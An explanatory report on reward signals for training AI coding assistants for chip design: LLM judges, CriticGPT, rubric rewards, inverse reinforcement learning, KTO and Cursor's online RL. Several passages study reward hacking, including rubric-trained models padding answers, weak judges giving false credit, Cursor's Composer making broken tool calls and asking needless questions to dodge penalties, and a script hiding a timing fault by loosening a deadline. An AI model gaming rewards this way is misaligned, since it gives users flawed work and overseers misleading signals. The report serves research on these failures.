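GPT-4 failed every easy and medium task for NVIDIA's in-house Python tool in the ChipNeMo tests. If it had to judge two scripts for that tool, it would be unable to identify which commands existed, and would probably choose the tidier-looking script. Training on its choices could make the policy's scripts tidier, but could not teach the policy commands that neither model has learned.

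The usual reply is that judging an answer is easier than producing one, and Lee and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they used a judge of the same size as the policy, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the fine-tuned model's 68% of the time. The researchers also skipped the reward model and had the judge rate each new answer directly from 1 to 10. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the model they were about to train, and people preferred the result 66% of the time.

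These tasks required little knowledge that the model lacked. It could presumably already recognise a clear summary, and training made it write clear summaries more often. For the in-house tool, the judge would need either the manual, to look up each command, or access to the tool itself. A reference answer can also help, although IBM's judge was still unreliable on individual explanations even with one.

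Tools help only if the judge uses them correctly. In a simulator, both counters from the earlier example would pass unless the judge raised and lowered the reset between two clock ticks. But choosing the right test is easier than predicting the whole circuit's behaviour, so a judge with a simulator should still do better than one that only reads the code.

### CriticGPT: helping a person to judge

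A model can also point out possible errors and leave the decision to a person. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to do this for code. Given a question and ChatGPT's answer, it quotes parts of the answer and comments on what might be wrong with them.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes how the critic was trained. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they had inserted the bugs, they knew what a good critique should find. They also recorded whether each critique was comprehensive, reported bugs that didn't exist or complained about trivial things. These qualities can conflict. A critique that finds a serious bug but also reports a nonexistent one may be more useful than one that correctly reports two minor faults.

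OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, a modest gain over the 50% expected if the groups were equally good. Deliberately inserted bugs may also be easier to spot than the ones models produce, as they were in Mahmud's Verilog tests. CriticGPT's ability did carry over to naturally occurring bugs to some extent, since people preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's for 63% of them, according to McKay's *OpenAI Unveils CriticGPT*.

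At a chip company, this approach would still have engineers use their own knowledge to decide. A comment that the reset takes effect between clock ticks could save an engineer a long search and take only a minute to check. Checking invented bugs would waste some of the time saved. To train a critic for Verilog, the company would still need engineers to insert bugs and rank critiques.

### Reward models and rare cases

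Whether people or a model supply the labels, a reward model has to generalise from them to new answers, and it may do this badly for unusual requests. Liu (2025) hypothesises in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* that reward models handle rare cases with separate circuits, which are groups of artificial neurons that work together. These circuits would get little training, so they would give unreliable scores that a policy could exploit.

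Liu proposes to look for neurons that are more active on rare cases than on common ones, and to change their activity to see whether the score changes. Developers would then create extra training examples that activate the weak circuits. The paper also gives an upper limit on the reward model's error on rare cases, which is its error on common cases plus two terms. One of these is proportional to

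√(number of rare-case circuits / number of rare training examples)

so four times as many rare examples would halve it. The other grows with the difference between the two kinds of circuit.

None of this has experimental support in reward models yet. Liu does not derive the limit and reports no tests of the method. The evidence is Liu's earlier research on how language models process rare words, and reward models may not treat rare preferences the same way. Even if the hypothesis is right, every extra training example needs a correct score, which for an unusual circuit would have to come from an engineer or a reliable test.

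## HealthBench and rubric rewards: experts write the criteria once

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for grading an answer. Experts write a rubric for a task once, and a language model can then use it to grade every answer the policy writes during training.

### HealthBench: 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria

OpenAI built HealthBench (2025) to measure how well models answer health questions, not to train them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to create it. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. One example of a criterion is whether an answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

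A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The score is

score = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Criteria that describe a mistake have negative weights, so an answer loses points for making it.

When HealthBench launched, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.32, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The newest models also scored higher than answers physicians wrote themselves. But physicians don't usually write chat-style answers, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the comparison is weak evidence of who gives better care.

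OpenAI checked the grader by having physicians mark answers too. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, each from one physician on whether one answer met one criterion. They cite a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes the measure as the plain average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". For each verdict,

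F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the times the grader gave that verdict correctly, FP the times it gave it wrongly and FN the times it should have given it but didn't. The physicians' verdict was "met" 77% of the time. A grader that always said "met" would therefore be right 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 did much better than that, though it still made plenty of errors.

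Physicians also disagreed with one another, splitting on 22.5% of cases. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and the model. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. If the same holds for chips, a company could get more consistent grading by stating details such as the tool version in each task.

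### A rubric for a timing script

Suppose an engineer asks for a script that reports the ten paths in a design with the least slack (time to spare). The rubric below, invented for illustration, has four criteria and one penalty.

| Criterion | Weight | Script A | Script B | Script C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the operating conditions in which the chip is slowest | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lists the ten paths with the least slack | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
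| Gives the start, end and slack of each path | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains each command in a comment | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty: changes the design's deadlines | −6 | No | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

Script B meets all four criteria but loosens a deadline from 2.0 to 2.5 nanoseconds. A signal that arrives at 2.3 nanoseconds then appears to have 0.2 nanoseconds of slack instead of −0.3, so the fault doesn't appear in the report. The penalty halves B's score.

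Script C assumes ordinary operating conditions, so its slack values are too optimistic. An engineer might call it useless, but it scores nearly as high as A because points for formatting and comments make up for the ones it loses.

A program could check the first three criteria and the penalty by running the script in the timing tool, so a language model would only need to grade the comments. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study in which combining automatic checks with rubric rewards worked better than either alone.

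### Rubrics as Rewards: training on the scores

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubric scores to train a model. Language models, rather than experts, generated most of the rubrics. GPT-4o generated them for about 20,000 medical questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions. Both used reference answers in place of expert guidance. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each.

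One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full correction is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended starting dose is about 150 because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric gives five points for the formula, five for recommending 150 and four for explaining why the first dose is only partial.

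The team tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge checks each criterion and a program calculates the weighted average, using fixed weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, comparing 16 answers to each question, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

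The implicit version worked best overall. Its HealthBench score was up to 31% higher than that of a model trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric, and it did up to 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These gains are relative, so a 31% rise would take a score of 20 to about 26. One generic rubric for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each question.

In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which they also had the physicians' rubrics, and tested on another 1,000.

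| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat ratings with a reference answer, but its lead in the table is only 0.3 points. The last two rows are more useful to a company with few experts, because they show that rubrics written by a model that saw a reference answer worked about as well as the physicians' own. An engineer might therefore need to write only a good script and let a model turn it into criteria.

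GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench results, so a policy that learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well on HealthBench too. The multiple-choice test doesn't have this problem, and the gain there was much smaller.

The exact weights may not matter much. In another test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall criteria left it unchanged. Gunjal's team suspect that models write these criteria poorly because it takes experience to anticipate the worst mistakes.

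### Expert rubrics for agents

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), Mehta, Panavas and colleagues at Surge AI, which sells expert-made training data, used rubrics written by experts. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 writing and planning tasks, each with 10 to 40 criteria. The share of criteria it met on new tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. Its success rate on MultiChallenge, a separate test of long conversations, rose from 41.1% to 51.2%.

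The agent experiment used GLM 4.6, a much larger open model, in CoreCraft, a simulated company where agents handle customer support. A task counts as solved only if the agent meets every criterion. After training, the model solved 36.8% of new CoreCraft tasks, up from 25.4%. It also improved from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks whose tools are quite different from CoreCraft's.

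Rubrics suit agents because they give partial credit. Even when every attempt fails, a rubric with 30 criteria can distinguish an attempt that meets 28 from one that meets 15. A criterion can also target a particular mistake, such as giving up after one failed search. Some agents in CoreCraft did this when they searched for "Vortex Labs" and got no results because the database had "VortexLabs". However, ordinary GRPO applies the total score to the whole run, so a missed criterion shows what went wrong but not at which step.

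Mehta and colleagues have a commercial interest in showing that expert rubrics work. They also did not train a second model on the same tasks using model-written rubrics, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the experts' knowledge. The result for the small model comes from a single training run.

*Co-ReAct* (2026) instead scores an agent's possible next steps. A language model writes a short rubric for the next step, and another model uses it to rank the candidates. The rubric writer's main reward depends on how well this ranking matches an expert one. The reward is 1 for the same order, 0 for the reverse and 0.5 on average for a random order. This could help work out which steps deserve credit, but someone has to supply the expert rankings first.

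Researchers are also trying rubric rewards in other fields that lack automatic checks. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference on AI in finance, proposes them for agents. *RUBAS* (2026) applies them to agent safety, with criteria that cover the agent's whole run.

### Answers that score higher and get worse

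Script C scored well despite getting the most important thing wrong. A policy in training can learn to do this systematically, because it can gain points by meeting the easy criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures this effect in medicine.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B using weighted sums of medical criteria as the reward. Its score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria about whether the answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

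The problem was present in the reward before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Cutting the trained model's answers by 42% did not restore the lost quality, so length was not the whole explanation.

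Their remedy, ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its credit if the answer does something such as delay urgent care. For the timing script, one group might contain the slow operating conditions, the ten paths and leaving the deadlines alone, worth 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 points. The other would contain the path details and the comments, worth 3. Script A would then score 15/18 (0.83) and B and C would each score 3/18 (0.17), which is much closer to an engineer's view.

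With ProRubric, the model scored 35.0 on the ordinary criteria and 36.8 on the main decisions. Both scores are higher than with the weighted sum, but the decision score is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers regard this as a trade-off, because the untrained model gave cautious answers that met few of the other criteria. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded all these answers, and no clinicians checked the result.

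Weighted sums did work for creative and other writing, where two judges working without a rubric preferred the trained model to the untrained one almost every time.

### Criteria nobody wrote

Experts can list what a good answer should contain more easily than every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 12,956 criteria from automatically generated rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether the content is true, or whether the answer avoids something it shouldn't include, carried 8.6%. The criteria physicians wrote for HealthBench also mostly rewarded answers for containing something, with corresponding shares of 76.1% and 22.5%.

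The team trained a model on such rubrics with a fairly reliable judge, then used three leading models to compare its medical answers with the untrained model's. With the rubric, these models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Its longer answers also contained more false claims.

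A conciseness criterion might help, but graders find such criteria hard to apply consistently. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two physicians reviewed the rubrics for 200 HealthBench cases and kept only criteria with a clear pass or fail, which left eight cases with no criteria. They discarded conciseness as too subjective.

The invented timing rubric also has gaps, since it doesn't penalise a script that takes six hours to run or overwrites last week's report. An engineer who notices this can add a penalty that applies to every later attempt, which is much quicker than redoing a set of rankings. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing such defects before training starts. *DRACO* (2026), which uses rubrics for long agent tasks, recommends describing what a bad run looks like before writing each criterion, and not penalising the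 same error twice.

### Judges that give credit too easily

Even a complete rubric can produce poor rewards if the judge applies it badly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they checked the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit and counted how many of these credits all three leading models rejected.

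During training with the weak judge, the share of bad credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

About 36% of the wrongly given credits were for criteria with several parts, where the judge gave credit even though only some parts were met. If one criterion covers both requirements, a weak judge might pass a script that lists the ten paths but uses the wrong operating conditions. This is a problem for ProRubric, which asks the judge for a single verdict on each group of criteria. It might be safer to have the judge check each criterion separately and let a program decide whether the group passes.

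Mehta's team test every criterion before using it. The expert grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict. The expert then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation, so the expert had to specify that only repeated stressed consonants counted. For the timing script, an engineer could change a deadline in a correct script and see whether the judge applied the penalty.

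*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly drops some of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on the same trick every time. All the answers compared in a step are scored on the same criteria, which keeps the comparison fair.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and monitored progress with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the medical score the model received from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% about 240 steps into training and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. Gao's team had found the same pattern with learned reward models. Dropout, which ignored about half the criteria, raised the stronger judge's average score for the model late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

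However, dropout hardly changed the best score each model reached. In medicine, the peak was 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with it. A developer who stopped training at the peak would get most of the benefit without dropout, but would need a better judge or some other warning to know when to stop.

Mahmoud's team propose a warning that needs no second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculate the average per token of

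log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric)

This value is usually negative, because the answer is more likely when the policy is given the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the criteria without the rubric, the value moves towards zero. When it stops rising, the policy has probably stopped improving. In all four of the team's main experiments, the value peaked within 100 training steps of the best score from the three leading models.

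Such warnings are easier to test if researchers know exactly when the cheating began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore gave a judge known biases. They could then see when a policy started to exploit each bias, and test an agent that looks for that point in training logs.

### Models that don't know what to ask for

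A language model can write rubrics cheaply, but the criteria it chooses may miss what matters. Mehta and colleagues cite a study that used the same judge with human-written and model-written rubrics and found that accuracy differed by about 27 points. Adding model-written rubrics brought diminishing returns, while adding human-written ones kept helping.

This seems to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that model-written rubrics worked as well as physicians'. The reference answers probably explain much of the difference, since they supplied knowledge the model might have lacked. Without them, the score with model-written rubrics was 32.0%, down from 35.9%.

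A general model writing a rubric for NVIDIA's in-house tools would need a reference script for the same reason. But a single reference script can make the rubric too narrow. If the script uses one command where another would also work, the model may write a rubric that requires that command, and the judge would then mark down correct scripts that use the other.

### What a rubric costs

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that expert rubrics cost more than automatic ones but give no figures. At the earlier average rate of $105 an hour, a rubric would cost roughly $315 if one engineer spent two hours writing and testing it and another spent an hour reviewing it. Rubrics for 1,000 tasks would then cost about $315,000, compared with the earlier estimate of $420,000 for 2,000 rankings of long agent runs.

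The training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had 300 steps, each with 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt, or 153,600 answers in total. With 1,000 tasks, each rubric would be used about 154 times. If grading an answer takes 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, grading the whole run would cost about $115 with GPT-4o-mini and about $2,500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at the prices Yang and colleagues give. The difference of about $2,400 is small next to the $315,000 spent on rubrics, so it would make little sense to choose the cheaper judge to save money.

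If the judge had to read 200,000 tokens for each long agent run, the cost of using Sonnet would rise to about $93,000. A company could reduce this by using programs to check as many criteria as possible and giving the judge only the parts of the run relevant to the rest.

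## Demonstrations and traces of use: learning from work that experts already do

Rankings and rubrics both take engineers away from designing chips. But engineers already write scripts and correct or discard the ones an assistant gives them. Developers can train a model on records of this work without asking anyone to grade answers.

Some of these records are demonstrations, in which an expert does a whole task. Others are traces of use, such as whether an engineer kept a generated script or changed it.

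### Inferring a reward from expert examples

The simplest way to use demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, as NVIDIA did with its experts' examples. But during this training the model never continues from its own mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake may reach a situation that no expert's record contains, where it is more likely to make another. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers. It will take about 0.5 wrong steps on average in a run of 30 steps, but about 19 in a run of 200.

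Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, apply this to language models. They look for the reward r that maximises the average, over the expert's answers y, of

log π_r(y|x)

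where π_r is the best policy for that reward under a KL penalty like InstructGPT's. To improve r, they change the reward model's parameters in the direction

(average of ∇r over the expert's answers) − (average of ∇r over the policy's answers)

This raises the score of what is typical of the expert and lowers the score of what is typical of the policy. The two averages cancel once the policy's answers match the expert's.

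The team alternates between training the policy against the current reward model and updating the reward model on new pairs. Each pair contains an expert's answer, labelled as preferred, and one from the policy, and the reward model is trained on these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. If an expert's timing script uses the operating conditions in which the chip is slowest and the policy's script doesn't, the reward model learns to score scripts with those conditions higher, and the policy starts to include them. In the next round the two scripts differ in something else, perhaps the layout of the report. Because the expert's answer is always labelled as preferred, the method gives the wrong label when the policy's script is better.

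In the first experiment, the "expert" was a language model with 6.9 billion parameters that other researchers had trained with RLHF to summarise Reddit posts. It wrote 10,000 summaries, which Zeng and colleagues used to train a model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o preferred the small model's summaries to the expert's 24% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 33% after inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning clearly did better, but the expert that wrote the demonstrations had itself been trained using human rankings. The team also didn't train a small model directly on human rankings for comparison, so we can't tell from this experiment whether demonstrations could replace those rankings.

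The second experiment used a public dataset of conversations and a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with supervised fine-tuning. Two rounds raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 5.37 to 6.60. SPIN, an earlier method that puts similar pairs into a DPO-style loss without a separate reward model, reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after two.

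The learned reward model picked the better answer in 69.8% of the pairs in a public test, up from 55.9% for the model it started from. But its accuracy on the pairs about safety fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, which is no better than guessing, possibly because good conversations contain too few examples of what to avoid. Similarly, a model wouldn't learn from an engineer's finished scripts that loosening a deadline is a serious mistake.

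### Trying what the expert didn't do

An agent can discover some mistakes by making them. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) have the agent try several other actions at each of an expert's recorded steps. They record what the environment returns, such as an error message or a changed web page. They use no reward, and nobody judges the result.

They use these records in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the agent learns to predict what each action leads to, by minimising

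loss = −Σ log p(next state | state, action)

and then has ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's steps. In self-reflection, the model sees the results of the expert's action and of an alternative, and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. It then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action. In one example, a shopper has a budget of $20, the expert picks a blue shirt for $15, and the agent tries a red one for $30. The explanation points out that the red shirt breaks the budget, a lesson that applies to other purchases too.

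Zhang and colleagues tested three models in eight environments, and both methods beat plain imitation every time. The table shows success rates for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, in six of the environments.

| Environment | Imitation only | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
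| TravelPlanner (trips with constraints) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Tau-Bench (customer service with tools) | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

For a company with few experts, the most useful result is how few demonstrations the agents needed. On WebShop, the methods did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than imitation did with all of them. On ALFWorld, they needed half the demonstrations to beat imitation. In three environments with automatic rewards, agents that started from early experience also scored higher after further training with GRPO. But the agents still failed more than 90% of the tasks on WebArena-Lite, which is probably the closest of the six environments to messy office software.

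The team also tried DPO, with the expert's action as the preferred one and the agent's alternative as the rejected one. Even the best version scored below both new methods, and training collapsed within tens of steps. This may be because an alternative can be just as good as the expert's action. The team suspects that equally good alternatives also explain why self-reflection improved less when the agent tried many alternatives at each step.

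An agent can use this method only if it can return to each recorded state. A developer can restore a code repository easily, but repeating a long place-and-route run for every alternative would take a lot of computing time. The results also have to reveal the mistake. Both versions of the counter with the reset compile, so an agent that only compiled them would see no difference.

### KTO: one answer, one label

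Traces of use rarely contain two answers to the same request. An engineer normally sees one script and either uses it or doesn't, so DPO has no pair to learn from. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. They based it on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. For each answer, KTO calculates a value:

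good answer: v = λ_good · σ(β · (r − z))

bad answer: v = λ_bad · σ(β · (z − r))

The term r is log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], which measures how much more likely training has made the answer. The reference point z estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from its start. The loss is λ − v, using the λ for that label, so training raises r for good answers and lowers it for bad ones.

Suppose an engineer kept a script, and training has raised its log-probability by 5. With β = 0.1, both λs at 1 and z = 2, the value is σ(0.3), or about 0.57. If z rises to 5, the value falls to 0.50. The policy therefore gains nothing from a change that shifts the log-probability of every script equally, and has to learn what distinguishes the good one.

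In tests on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better. One model scored 40.0% on school mathematics problems after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. KTO also doesn't need equal numbers of good and bad labels. When Ethayarajh and colleagues threw away 90% of the good examples and gave the remaining good examples about 13 times the weight, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data. An assistant could therefore still provide usable data even if engineers discard most of its scripts.

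However, the team got most of these labels by splitting preference pairs, calling the preferred answer good and the other bad. The annotators had read both answers to judge them, whereas an engineer who discards a script may have been interrupted before reading it. A discarded script is therefore not necessarily a bad one.

KTO gives little weight to examples that conflict strongly with what the model has learned, which helps if the labels are wrong. With β = 0.1 and z = 0, a good answer whose log-probability has fallen by 50 has about 1/38 of the influence of one whose probability hasn't changed. But the same weighting could make the model ignore a correct script that uses a rare, essential command.

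### Learning from edits

An edit contains more information than a label, because it shows what the user wanted instead. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents PRELUDE, a framework that stores a written description of the user's preferences and leaves the model unchanged. When a user edits an answer substantially, a language model describes the preference that would explain the edit, such as "bullet points, brief". For a new request, the software finds the most similar past requests, combines the preference descriptions stored with them and adds the result to the prompt.

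The researchers measured the simulated user's effort by the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. Across 200 requests, their method reduced that effort by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Learning a single preference for everything led to more editing of summaries than no learning at all, because the user wanted emojis in one kind of text and a question-and-answer format in another.

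GPT-4 simulated the user, following preferences that the team had written for it, all of them about style. In a small human check, seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred the new method's summary to the best alternative's in 73% of the pairs. Still, the method could suit a small group of engineers, because it can learn from a single edit and they can read and correct what it has inferred.

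The size of an edit is a poor guide to how serious the mistake was. Deleting "or posedge reset" from the counter changes only a few tokens but alters when the circuit resets, while renaming every signal changes far more tokens without affecting the circuit's behaviour.

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) train models on users' edits in three ways. They treat the edited answer as preferred to the original, as an example to imitate, or as a sign of how much editing the original needed. They prove that the best method depends on the user, the data and the model. On two tasks adapted from PRELUDE, combining all three worked better than using any one alone.

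*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion system at Tencent Cloud that uses developers' edits as examples to imitate. When a developer moves elsewhere, the system records the code they left where the cursor had been. Another language model cuts this down to the part that would have been useful as a suggestion. Training on the results raised the share of suggestions that developers accepted from 25.7% to 35.7%. The researchers call the code left in place ground truth, although it may contain bugs.

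### Cursor's rewards from accepted suggestions

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next change. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept. In September 2025, the model was handling over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. They trained it with the policy gradient and illustrate the reward with a simplified version:

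| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The user rejects it | −0.25 |
| The model suggests nothing | 0 |

If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore does best to make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Estimating the policy gradient requires suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor sends each new version to users and collects their reactions, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

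The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers mostly benefited from having fewer bad suggestions to read.

Acceptance rates are also easy to raise in unhelpful ways. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing on them could favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. Rejections can also mislead. An open-source imitation of Cursor's system, described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if an engineer spends 15 seconds checking the suggestion and then accepts it.

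In March 2026, Cursor reported using the same approach for an agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and releasing a new version of the Composer model as often as every five hours. In a comparison on real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

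Composer also learned to exploit its reward in two ways. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid a negative reward by making a broken call when it was likely to fail. Later, it asked the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. When Jackson and colleagues noticed that the model was making fewer edits, they changed the reward. An engineer should want an agent to ask about an ambiguous reset, but the old reward encouraged questions even when the request was clear.

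### One script, three reactions

Suppose an engineer asks an assistant for a script that reports the ten paths with the least slack. The script runs, but it assumes ordinary operating conditions instead of the slowest ones. The engineer might respond in any of three ways.

| Reaction | Training data | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the script | A "good" label for KTO | The script looked useful enough to keep | Whether the engineer checked the operating conditions, and whether another script would have been better |
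| Corrects the conditions and renames two variables | A pair for DPO, or an example to imitate | Which lines the engineer wanted to change | Which change mattered, and whether the untouched lines are right |
| Discards it | A "bad" label for KTO | The engineer didn't use it this time | Whether it was wrong, or the engineer found an old script or no longer needed one |

The edit is the most informative of the three, but it takes the engineer the most work. A short question such as "Were the slack values wrong?" would partly clarify why an engineer discarded a script. Engineers may not answer it, though, just as many of IBM's engineers gave no useful feedback.

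### Thanks for a failed attempt

Feedback from use can reward a mistake that users don't notice. The earlier script, for example, hid a timing fault by loosening a deadline. Suppose engineers accept such scripts 80% of the time, because the reports look clean, and accept correct scripts that report faults 60% of the time. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the faulty scripts earn 0.55 on average and the correct ones 0.35, so training favours the faulty ones.

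In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated what happens when a small model trains every night on the attempts that appear to have satisfied its users. In one set of tests, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not whether the agent had completed the task. A separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

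In shopping tasks, where users did know the outcome, an early version of the system counted polite remarks about failures as approval, and three of its five training runs collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to a model trained on the true outcomes. They then declined slowly because there were too few examples to learn from, even though few failures got into the training data. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and all the users were simulated, so larger models with real users may behave differently.

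Logs of real coding sessions also give some reason for concern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. It reports that 59% of the code the agents wrote survived into the developers' commits, the versions they saved to the project, and that agent-written code introduced more security vulnerabilities than human-written code. Survival in a project is better evidence of quality than a developer pressing Tab to accept the code, but vulnerable code can survive too.

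### Few users and late bugs

Cursor can learn from small differences because it has many users. A team of 20 engineers who each request five scripts a day from an assistant for an in-house tool would generate only 100 scripts a day. To detect a rise in acceptance from 50% to 52%, with a gap of twice the standard error, the company would need about 5,000 scripts from each of two versions of the model. That would take 100 working days, and the tool itself might change in that time.

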